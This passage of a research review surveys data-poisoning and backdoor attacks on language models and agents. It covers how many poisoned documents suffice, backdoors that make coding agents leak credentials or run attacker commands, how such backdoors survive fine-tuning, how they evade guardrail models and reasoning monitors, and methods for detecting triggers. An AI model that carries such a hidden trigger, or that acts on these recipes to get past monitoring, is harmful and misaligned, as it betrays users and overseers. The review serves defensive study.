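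A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. For the 600-million-weight model trained on 12 billion tokens, the poisoned share is

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.0035\%$$

The same documents make up 420,000 of the 13-billion-weight model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. The share fell by a factor of almost 22, yet the attack worked about as well. The table shows how many documents of this length the attacker would have needed under each assumption.

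| Model | Training tokens | Fixed count | Fixed share of 0.0035% | Fixed share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion | 250 | 250 | About 7,100 |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion | 250 | About 5,400 | About 155,000 |

The result is also more consistent with the earlier one than the different units make it seem. The lowest dose that clearly worked for Zhang and colleagues was 1 million tokens, and the next dose down, 100,000 tokens, did not clearly work. Here, the 100 documents that failed contain about 168,000 tokens, and the 250 that succeeded contain 420,000. This comparison is rough because the documents differed between the studies.

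### Checking that the count was responsible

Larger models learn more from each example, and in these experiments they also had more clean data. A constant result could therefore come from two effects that happen to cancel out. The runs with half and double the data help rule this out, because they vary the amount of clean data while keeping model size fixed.

Souly and colleagues also tested this on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway point and used poisoned examples to teach a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but attack success rates were similar for models trained on the same number of them. The models rarely switched language without the trigger, even when a similar-looking phrase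 replaced it.

The distribution of poisoned examples across batches had some effect. Developers train a model on batches of examples and adjust its weights once per batch. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples in each batch, it took more of them in total for the attack to work. They suspect that the number of adjustments made on poisoned batches matters as well as the number of poisoned examples.

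Another test used Pythia checkpoints from early, middle and late in training, and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. All three learned the backdoor within about four batches, although the last had seen roughly four times as much clean text as the first. Four batches of 1,024 examples contain about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250, so 250 is not a universal threshold. The evidence better supports the finding that adding clean data barely changes the threshold within a given setting.

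The fine-tuning experiments point the same way. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that it made little difference. A formula fitted to the results gives the attack success rate for β poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

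With 30 poisoned examples, this formula predicts about 80% success in a dataset of 1,000 and 76% in one of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit nearly as well, so the small difference between the two rates matters more than their exact values.

The researchers repeated the language-switching test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced more than 80% success at all three dataset sizes, though the attack needed more examples under more cautious training settings. The order of the data also mattered. The attack worked best when the poisoned examples were evenly mixed into the data, and clean fine-tuning afterward could reduce the Llama backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers who fine-tuned an agent also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than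 their share of the data, but they needed roughly 750 to 1,000.

### False claims and general damage

Unlike a rare trigger, a false claim about a well-known subject has to compete with true statements in the clean data. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025) tested such claims. Alber and colleagues had a commercial model write 50,000 fake medical articles for less than $100. They mixed some of these into the training data of models with 1.3 billion and 4 billion weights, then checked hundreds of passages the models wrote about medical topics for harmful content. The attack used no trigger, so harmful content could reach anyone who asked about the subject.

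In the first experiments, fake articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that later experiments used as little as 0.001%, and harmful completions still rose by 4.8%. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. At an average of 600 tokens per article, 0.001% is about 520 articles in the smaller model's dataset and 1,750 in the larger one's. The effect is small compared with that of a backdoor that works almost every time, but it doesn't depend on an unusual trigger phrase that a doctor or patient could avoid.

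Alber and colleagues also built a filter for the model's output. It breaks a passage into simple medical claims, such as that a drug treats a disease, and looks for each claim in a database of more than 400,000 known relationships. The review reports that the filter caught 91.9% of harmful passages, though roughly a fifth of the passages it flagged were harmless. The method needs a reliable database of the subject, and few subjects have one as good as medicine's.

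The medical study measured poison only as a share of the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, but they used more training data for larger models, so counts can also be compared. They planted short texts that favoured one company over a rival and measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

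A model with 65 million weights, poisoned at 0.01%, was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 percentage points. A model with 709 million weights, poisoned at 0.001%, was trained on about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1 points. The effect was about the same although the poisoned share was ten times smaller, so the number of poisoned tokens seems to have mattered more than their share even without a trigger, at least before fine-tuning. The web probably contains few direct comparisons of these companies on the planted points, so there may have been little other training data to counteract the poison.

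Other evidence suggests that more clean data weakens some of what a model learns. *Hubble* (2025) is a set of models built to study memorisation. Researchers inserted chosen passages into datasets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and models trained on the larger dataset memorised the passages less well, an effect the researchers call dilution. This may differ from the backdoor results because remembering a particular passage is a different task from learning a pattern that hundreds of documents share.

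The share clearly matters when an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the perplexity of clean test text under poisoned and clean models and found an approximate power law:

$$\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here ε is the poisoned share, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. A simple mathematical argument predicts *a* = 2, so halving the share would quarter the damage, because a well-trained model is near a minimum of its error, where small changes to the model barely raise the error. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and length of training, which Halder and colleagues attribute to the influence of rare examples. Their experiments used larger shares of poison than studies of backdoors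 do. Damage of this kind takes a lot of poisoned data and is visible in routine tests, so a developer has less reason to worry about it than about a backdoor.

### What survives later training

Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor at the end of pretraining, before the models were trained as assistants. They acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an attack that persists through realistic later training, and their smaller tests suggest that it might not. Further clean pretraining slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia. As a stand-in for safety training, they also taught models to answer German questions in English. This reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples reduced it to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

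The most demanding test so far is in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens and then turned them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. All the later training was clean and had three stages: worked examples, preferences and practice on tasks with automatic scoring. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a program chosen by the attacker. The trigger was a rare string for one set of models and, for another, an ordinary-looking kind of file path that could appear in a user's own request.

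Poison made up 0.1% of the data, about 500,000 short documents. The table gives the finished agents' attack success rates for the more effective poison design, in which documents stated the rule in plain prose. Hu and colleagues ran each test prompt 32 times and mainly report how often at least one run produced the command.

| Model | Ordinary trigger, at least 1 of 32 runs | Ordinary trigger, single run | Rare trigger, at least 1 of 32 runs | Rare trigger, single run |
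|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Unpoisoned models never produced the command, and poisoned models scored just as well on ordinary tasks. Counting results across 32 runs makes sense for an attacker who needs only one success among many users. The chance that a single user who triggers the backdoor once will get the command is lower, but still about 50% in the worst case.

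Hu and colleagues tried this backdoor with 250 documents in five runs across the three sizes, and no finished agent produced the command. With 2,500 documents, fully trained agents produced it on at most 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Their documents were much shorter than those of Souly and colleagues, but 2,500 of them contain about 500,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 that had been enough to make models produce gibberish.

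The effect of a fixed number of poisoned documents also differed between models. The same 50,000 documents gave a success rate of 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-weight model and 0.8% in the 4-billion-weight model, which trained on two and a half times as much data. This looks like dilution by the extra data, but each figure comes from a single run, and elsewhere in the study results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. The planted behaviour was more complex than gibberish and also had to survive more training, so the experiment can't show which of these raised the number of documents required.

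Action-level governance could block this command. Hu and colleagues recommend such monitoring because they doubt that developers can guarantee clean data.

Findings differ on whether larger models retain more of the effect of poisoning. In the agent experiment, attack success rose with model size. Graf and colleagues found the opposite after fine-tuning their models on clean conversations. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift towards the favoured company, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Before fine-tuning, the shift was about the same at every size.

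The two experiments overlap in model size, so size alone can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that ordinary conversations resemble questions about which company is better, while the agents' clean training included no examples of what to do when the trigger appeared. Persistence isn't unusual, even when the text is not an attack. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studied how non-attack text about AI affects models that learn from it, found effects that lasted through later training and even through further fine-tuning on unrelated tasks.

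### How much poison passes the filters

All the training experiments above put poison directly into the dataset, but a real attacker first has to get it past a crawler and the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues measured this for public comments on web pages. They replaced existing comments in archived pages with planted text, without posting anything on live sites, and ran the pages through the open tools used to build Dolma 3, a recent training dataset.

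Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages they examined. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived when the software extracted plain text from the page. The filters then removed pages that looked malformed, were not in English or scored low for quality, which left 5.5%. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the dataset:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

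The filters removed most of the planted text without detecting that it was poison. Pages with their original comments survived only slightly more often, at 7.2%.

Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data, which they consider feasible with automated posting. The target of 250 comes from the gibberish experiment, where poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them would contain far less poison. The websites' spam defences could also lower the success rate. However, an attacker who controlled whole pages would not have to rely on comments.

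Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that this had a more selective effect, removing gibberish poison but keeping about two-thirds of planted false claims. A rewriting model tends to preserve a text's meaning, and random tokens have none. Zhang and colleagues similarly expected that filters for improbable text might catch the gibberish attack, while biased or false statements in fluent English would probably pass. The gibberish attack, which has the best evidence for a fixed count of 250 poisoned documents, is therefore also one of the easier ones to filter out.

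Partial filtering is also less effective if an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed percentage of the training data. Removing 60% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, which was too few in the gibberish experiment, but an attacker who expected this would plant more. Planting more soon becomes impractical if the attack needs a fixed percentage, but it may not if a few hundred documents are enough, which is why Hu and colleagues say that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document.

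### From 13 billion weights to the largest models

The developers of the largest models use far more data than any of these experiments did. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens, which is 42 times the largest dataset that Souly and colleagues used. That dataset was itself 43 times their smallest, so applying their result to 11 trillion tokens assumes that the pattern holds over about the same range again. If it does, 250 documents would be enough, even though they would make up only about 0.000004% of the data. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the data would have to plant more than 6 million documents of the same length.

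Simple backdoors would probably still form at that scale during pretraining, since neither model size nor the amount of clean data made much difference over the range tested. The evidence that they would persist in a finished product is much weaker. The 2026 experiments support the idea that the number of poisoned documents matters, but none repeats the gibberish test on a larger model, and the agent experiment found no effect from 250 documents. Many developers also add a stage of carefully selected text between pretraining and fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues don't know how this would affect the poison. They expect the largest models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they base this on a trend across three sizes, the largest with 4 billion weights.

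Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors at several doses in a large training run and check which ones survive to the end. Outside researchers can't afford such a run, but a developer that is training the model anyway would only have to add a few documents.

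## Experiments on poisoned fine-tuning data and reused models

Even firms that sell AI products may build on somebody else's checkpoint. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Cursor, a maker of coding tools, which built its Composer 2 model by further training the open model Kimi K2.5.

Many checkpoints don't come from a well-known developer. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered their weights so that they rarely refuse requests. Harabor, Ye and colleagues report in *Ghost Hunt* that individuals uploaded most of these models and that some have been downloaded millions of times. Comparing an abliterated model with the original reveals little about whether it was also tampered with in other ways,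 because abliteration itself changes the weights.

To train an agent, a developer needs records of what an agent observed at each step of a task and what it did next. Paying people to produce these records is expensive, so developers often have a strong "teacher" model do the tasks and then fine-tune a cheaper "student" model on its records. A bad record can therefore come from a data supplier or from a website the teacher visited.

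### Three points of attack on an agent

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested tampering with the fine-tuning data, the base model and the environment where the teacher model works. One benchmark, τ-Bench, has the agent use tools to look up and change orders for simulated customers of a shop or an airline. The other, WebArena-Lite, has 165 tasks on websites. The planted behaviour was always to send private information, such as a customer's details or the user's goal, to an outside server. Attack success is the share of tasks in which the agent did this, and task success is the share it completed.

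An attacker who supplied fine-tuning data needed few poisoned examples. On the shop tasks, Boisvert and colleagues added poisoned examples to 4,000 clean ones. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned examples, worked in 1% of tasks with 80, and worked in 97% with 100. The web agents trained on 45,000 single steps, and the attack needed at least 225 poisoned steps to work and worked 99% of the time with 454.

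These thresholds look similar to the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments, a comparison Boisvert and colleagues also make. But they held the amount of clean data constant within each benchmark, so their results can't show whether the number of poisoned examples mattered or their share of the data.

Larger models were no safer. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, the attack worked in 47% of tasks for a model with 3 billion weights and in more than 99% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The models also learned a trigger made of ordinary words far more easily than a random string of characters, with success rates of 98% and 8% for the same share of poisoned data. Developers therefore can't assume that poisoned examples will contain strange-looking text.

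The attacker may not need to supply any data. Boisvert and colleagues planted an instruction in a web page, or in the output of a tool, where the teacher model would read it while collecting records. When the teacher followed the instruction, its record showed an agent reading that text and leaking data, and the student model learned to do the same. In the web experiment, other models labelled each record and scored its quality, and the poisoned records that passed this filter made up 2.3% of the data.

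Because the planted instruction was itself the trigger in these tests, the attack could have been ordinary prompt injection. To check, Boisvert and colleagues tried the same text on the students before fine-tuning. It worked in 17% of the shop tasks and 41% of the web tasks, compared with 100% and 92% afterwards. Some of this increase might come from the students getting better at using tools in general, since the web student could complete hardly any tasks before fine-tuning.

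A developer might also start from a model that already has a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned heavily poisoned models on clean data, but this did not remove the backdoor for either τ-Bench or web tasks. For τ-Bench, they used up to 5,000 examples, though only 70 were airline tasks and the rest were general examples of tool use. For web tasks, they used the original dataset with the poison removed, which should have been a strong remedy.

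| What the attacker alters | Benchmark | Poisoned share | Attack success | Success on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | τ-Bench, shop | 2.5% | 97% | Similar to clean fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning data | WebArena-Lite | 1% | 99% | Similar to clean fine-tuning |
| Teacher's environment | τ-Bench, shop | 5% | 100% | Rose from 23% to 44% |
| Teacher's environment | WebArena-Lite | 2.3% | 92% | Rose from 0.6% to 16% |
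| Base model | τ-Bench, airline | 50%, then clean data | Above 90% | Rose at first |
| Base model | WebArena-Lite | 25%, then clean data | 100% | Rose at first |

The fine-tuning as a whole produces the gains on ordinary tasks, so a developer who tracks only task success would see the poisoned agent as an improvement on the original model.

### How the safeguards did

Boisvert and colleagues screened the data with four guardrail models, which developers train to flag harmful content. On directly poisoned data, none caught more than 8% of the poisoned examples. The one that caught the most also flagged 9% of the clean web data and 52% of the clean shop data, apparently because shop conversations contain many addresses and card numbers.

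Screening worked better on one of the two datasets from a poisoned environment, where the records contained a visible instruction. AprielGuard caught 69% of the poisoned web examples without a single false alarm. On the shop data it caught only 10%, and the best of the four caught 21%. The poison left over would have been

$$1{,}242 \times (1 - 0.693) \approx 381 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 200 \times (1 - 0.208) \approx 158$$

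examples for the web and the shop. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this is still enough, because 225 and 100 had been enough when they poisoned the data directly. That is plausible for the shop. For the web it is weaker, since 225 was the smallest number that had any effect, and both thresholds came from a different trigger.

The researchers tested Watch the Weights on the backdoored base models. This method looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights. It flagged every malicious case, but also 97% of the harmless τ-Bench tasks and all of the harmless web tasks, so its alarms barely helped distinguish malicious cases from harmless ones. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the data they used to define normal behaviour, which didn't resemble the agent's real work closely enough.

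They also asked models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family to judge the agent's actions as it worked. On the web tasks, GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action with no false alarms, while the larger GPT-5 caught only 29%. On τ-Bench, GPT-5 mini caught no malicious actions and flagged 89% of the harmless cases. These judges are more than a year old and newer ones may do better, but the difficulty on τ-Bench would remain because sending customer data somewhere can be a legitimate part of the agent's task.

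A blanket ban on sending personal data to unknown servers would have stopped this leak. Boisvert and colleagues expect that an attacker would then choose an action the agent is allowed to take, such as changing permissions or deleting records.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Screening can miss harmful training data because the examples may look harmless, as Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. In another test, the teacher had learned to give harmful answers, and students trained on its numbers sometimes gave harmful answers too.

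The traits passed from the teacher to the student when both started from the same base model, but they did not reliably pass between models with different bases.

A short calculation shows why the base matters. Suppose that the student has the base model's weights θ and the teacher has θ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any given input, their outputs differ by about *J*δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's output, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, where η is the size of the step. Comparing this with the teacher's own change gives

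$$\delta \cdot (\eta J^{\top} J \delta) = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's weights never move away from the teacher's, whatever the input was about. Copying the teacher's numbers also copies a little of δ, the small change that made the teacher like owls. If the student has a different base, its weights don't differ from the teacher's by δ, and the argument fails. The argument also covers only one small step, so it helps explain the experimental result but doesn't guarantee it for a whole course of fine-tuning.

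A developer who trains one version of a model on the output of another version is therefore the most exposed. But the experiment tested broad tendencies, so it doesn't show that a backdoor with a particular trigger would pass through number lists in the same way.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Hubinger and colleagues brought attention to this question with *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained a model to write secure or vulnerable code depending on a trigger, such as the year mentioned in the prompt, and then put it through safety training. According to Zhan and colleagues, this backdoor stayed active even after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one setting, when the trigger was present, the model produced slightly more vulnerable code than it had before safety training. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or a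 sign that the model had become more capable.

Safety training of this sort does little to remove a backdoor. If the trigger never appears in training, the model never shows the bad behaviour, so training can't penalise it. Training on clean data can still weaken a backdoor by accident, because it changes the model's weights.

Boisvert and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples. They predicted that reinforcement learning based on task success would not remove a backdoor, since the backdoored agents still completed their tasks. Zhan and colleagues tested this prediction on three Qwen coding models, in which they planted a backdoor that uploaded a file of credentials when a certain comment appeared in the code. To simulate an unsuspecting developer, they then applied 3,000 updates of clean fine-tuning followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

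| Model | Version released by the attacker | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | Ordinary backdoor | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion weights | Strengthened backdoor | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | Ordinary backdoor | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion weights | Strengthened backdoor | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | Ordinary backdoor | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion weights | Strengthened backdoor | 37% | 36% |

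The ordinary backdoors had worked 100% of the time before the developer's training, so most of the drop in their success rate came from fine-tuning and almost none from reinforcement learning. Each figure is based on 100 test inputs, so a change of one or two percentage points isn't meaningful. In a second test with the trigger placed earlier in the task, the success rate in the 30-billion-weight model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues don't know why it rose or whether it would do so again.

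The strengthened versions had extra training before release, meant to help the backdoor survive later fine-tuning. An attacker who expects customers to fine-tune a model can evidently prepare for it.

It isn't clear why clean fine-tuning removed so much of the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' experiment and so little in Boisvert and colleagues' work. About half of the examples used to plant the backdoor were poisoned in both Zhan and colleagues' experiment and the τ-Bench experiment, so the dose of poison doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that Zhan and colleagues' clean data resembled the agent's later work, whereas most of the clean τ-Bench data didn't. But the web agents' backdoor still worked every time after they were trained on a clean copy of their own original data. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, clean fine-tuning could almost eliminate a backdoor in a Llama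 model. Given these mixed results, a developer can't assume that clean fine-tuning will remove a backdoor or that it will leave one intact.

Zhan and colleagues' largest model also became much worse at fixing software once backdoored, which the attack figures don't show. The clean version solved 33.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a test of fixing real software faults, while the backdoored versions solved 5% to 7% at release and never recovered. A developer who ran the benchmark on both the original and the copy would have noticed the drop at once. The comparison wouldn't have helped at the two smaller sizes, because the original models solved no tasks.

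### Coding agents that run an attacker's commands

In November 2026, Microsoft security researchers warned in the post *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Three of them also took part in a long experiment on poisoned checkpoints, which *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

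In an experiment by Syros and colleagues, the attacker fine-tunes an open model on poisoned records and publishes it as a useful coding model. They used Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion weights, small enough to run on an ordinary user's machine. The poisoned records were meant to make an agent running the model issue a harmful command whenever it read a file or tool output containing the trigger. The command would delete the user's working files, leak the commands the user typed or open the machine to outside access.

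They started with about 2,400 clean records and gave the dose of poison, ρ, as a percentage of that number. They also added one extra clean record for every poisoned one, to teach the model to act only on the trigger. The poisoned share of the whole training set is therefore

$$\frac{\rho}{1 + 2\rho}$$

so a stated dose of 50% means that 25% of the records were poisoned. An attacker hiding examples in somebody else's dataset could hardly manage that. One who publishes the finished model can use as many as needed.

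| Stated dose | Poisoned records | Success on tasks like those in training | Success in unfamiliar software projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | Up to about 240 | Some | None |
| 25% | About 600 | 86–100% | 33–63% |
| 50% | About 1,200 | 86–100% | 84–95% |

Given the results in the last column, the low thresholds from other studies may not hold when an agent is used in a new setting. Boisvert and colleagues tested their shop agents on new tasks in the same shop, and their 100 examples might not have been enough if the agents had been used elsewhere.

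The backdoor also worked, though less often, when the model ran in agent software it hadn't trained with. The training records used Claude Code's format, and in that program the backdoor succeeded 97% and 91% of the time for the two models. The rates were 74% and 77% in a similar program called Pi, and 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex, which takes commands in a different form. Syros and colleagues could also restrict the backdoor to one program, and it then never activated in the other program they tried. A company that tests a downloaded model therefore needs to test it in the software it will use.

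Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary coding. Syros and colleagues report that a short round of reinforcement learning recovered most or all of the loss, and the smaller model's results support this. Its score on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, fell from 31.0% to 24.1% with the backdoor, then rose to 35.6% after the reinforcement learning. On SWE-bench Verified, a larger test of fixing real software bugs, it ended two points below its original score.

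The evidence of recovery is less convincing for the larger model. After the repair, it scored 36.5% on the first benchmark and 47.3% on the second, compared with 40.9% and 54.3% for the original. The claim of recovery holds for this model only if one excludes the runs that hit the time limit, but those runs matter to a user waiting for an answer. The repair barely changed the backdoors. In unfamiliar projects, the backdoor's success rate in the smaller model went from 94.8% to 96.2%.

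These models write out their reasoning before they act, and the attack depended on poisoned examples in which that reasoning explicitly mentioned the trigger. Without those mentions, the attack's success rates in unfamiliar projects fell from 95% to 1% and from 84% to 0%. An operator who monitors the reasoning could therefore catch a backdoor like this one. But Syros and colleagues mention other attacks in which the visible reasoning looks harmless, so monitoring it can't rule out a backdoor.

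The dose here isn't comparable to those in the pretraining results. Hu and colleagues counted tokens in a very large body of text and assumed an attacker with no control over later training. Syros and colleagues counted whole records of agents at work, and assumed the attacker controlled everything up to publication.

### An hour and less than $100

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, according to *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026). Paxton-Fear is a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and also works for the security company Semgrep. ThreatCluster (2026) adds that ten malicious training examples were enough to make the model run remote code. That would be far fewer than in the experiments above, but ThreatCluster is an automated news digest, so it is weak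 evidence for the claim.

The price covers altering the model but not persuading anyone to download it. A single demonstration also can't show how reliably the method works on other models or how well the backdoor would survive a customer's own fine-tuning. According to the headline of TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the test, larger models are more dangerous. The controlled experiments only partly support this. Boisvert and colleagues saw a jump between 3 and 7 billion weights and then no further change, and Syros and colleagues found no consistent effect of size.

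Even so, it seems well established that the attack takes few resources. The security company AISLE reports a similar test in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. Its researcher backdoored five open-weight models of different designs using a single small adapter, a set of extra weights that modifies a model without retraining all of it. The models behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried, but inserted malicious code every time the user asked for a change to the Linux kernel.

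An attacker may not need training data. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that Microsoft's researchers turned a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by directly editing fewer than ten of its neurons. It also reports that advanced AI agents can spot such edits.

### What the researchers decided for the attacker

In all of these experiments, the researchers made sure that the victim had the poisoned model or data and that the trigger appeared. They also knew what kind of work the agent would do and what command format its tools expected. A real attacker would have to guess some of this. Zhan and colleagues did, however, keep the developer's training data separate from the attacker's.

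Suppose that one task in 1,000 contains the trigger and that the backdoor works 20% of the time, as in Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model after the developer's training. The agent would then misbehave in

$$0.001 \times 0.20 = 0.0002$$

of its tasks, or one in 5,000. A company that tries the model on 200 tasks would probably see nothing, while one that runs 100,000 tasks a month could expect about 20 leaks. The 20% comes from an experiment and the one in 1,000 is made up. None of these studies measures how often a trigger would turn up in real use, or how many people would adopt the model in the first place.

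The experiments may also understate the danger in places. A determined attacker can try many designs and publish only the best, whereas Syros and colleagues kept their models off public sites and nobody outside the laboratory had a reason to improve them. The trigger in AISLE's test is a task that some programmers do every day, so the attacker does not need to insert an unusual phrase into anyone's files.

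## Tests of methods for detecting a poisoned model

A company that downloads a checkpoint can examine the model before using it. It has the weights, but it usually doesn't have the training data and doesn't know whether the model has a trigger. Researchers have developed several kinds of test that differ in what else the company needs to run them and what it learns from the results.

| Approach | What the company needs besides the weights | What it gets |
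|---|---|---|
| Searching over inputs | An idea of the bad behaviour | Candidate triggers |
| Extracting memorised training text | A way to score changes in the output | Candidate triggers |
| Reading statistics of the weights | The base model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it | A word from the trigger |
| Comparing the model with its base | The base model | A list of words related to the change |
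| Monitoring the model in use | Access to its internal activity or output probabilities | An alarm about a particular input |

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Ordinary tests almost never include the trigger, which may not be something a user types. The backdoor in *SilentCall* leaked credentials only when the system date fell in a particular year, so a company that tested the model before that year would have found nothing wrong.

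Trying every possible trigger isn't practical either. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which is small for a language model, the number of four-token phrases is

$$49{,}152^4 \approx 5.8 \times 10^{18}$$

A trigger is easier to find if the backdoor also responds to similar phrases. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave poisoned models random parts of a five-token trigger. A single token activated the backdoor about half the time in a model with 270 million weights, and three or more tokens often activated it in a model with 8 billion. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words also activated the backdoors it studied. But Souly and colleagues found that a similar-looking phrase rarely activated their language-switching backdoor, so defenders can't rely on similar phrases to reveal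 a backdoor.

### Searching over inputs

The largest test of trigger searches is *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a collection of roughly 800 poisoned models released in July 2026. Hughes and colleagues made them by fine-tuning six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The planted behaviours were complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, answering in a very negative tone and criticising one public figure. Some triggers were a single token or a short phrase. Others were names for a certain politician, a style of writing or, in the models that criticised a public figure, any mention of that figure. Hughes and colleagues assumed that a defender knows which behaviour to worry about but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

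The simplest search worked best. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger, and in the top three in 17.

This is easier than a real search, because the list was built to include the trigger. A defender could guarantee the same for single-token triggers by trying the whole vocabulary, but the number of answers needed grows quickly for longer triggers. Testing 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million answers, and testing every ordered pair of those tokens would take 86 billion. A search over tokens also can't find a trigger that is a topic or a writing style, unless some token happens to bring up the topic.

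The results from Hughes and colleagues show that false detections can be very common, although the paper doesn't give a single rate. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model trained to comply with harmful requests, the median random token had a success rate of 53%. In a 4-billion-weight Qwen model trained to label harmful requests as safe, 97% of random tokens changed the label. That would leave a defender with about 23,000 candidates, at most one of which is the planted trigger. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked only 345th.

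The abstract's claim that this search finds the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective" is therefore too strong, since a trigger can work well and still not stand out. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model so easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself. That may be true, but such a model could also be one of the thousands of public models whose makers deliberately weakened their refusals.

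Three searches using more sophisticated methods never found the planted trigger. They start with an arbitrary string and repeatedly replace tokens, using the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would make the bad behaviour more likely. Many strings can make a model comply with a harmful request, so these searches found general-purpose jailbreaks instead. The organisers of an earlier competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, saw similar results. Khilar (2026) reports in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that gradient-based searches there recovered about 16% of triggers on Pythia models, no better than sampling random sentences.

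Hughes and colleagues found a way to separate many jailbreaks from triggers. For each candidate, they measured how strongly small changes to the input affected the link between the model's weights and a behaviour such as refusing. Planted triggers reduced this measure more than jailbreaks did. Filtering on it removed most false candidates and kept nearly all the real triggers. But the paper gives a cutoff of 0.70 in its method and 0.80 in its results, so the filter still needs testing on new models with a cutoff fixed in advance.

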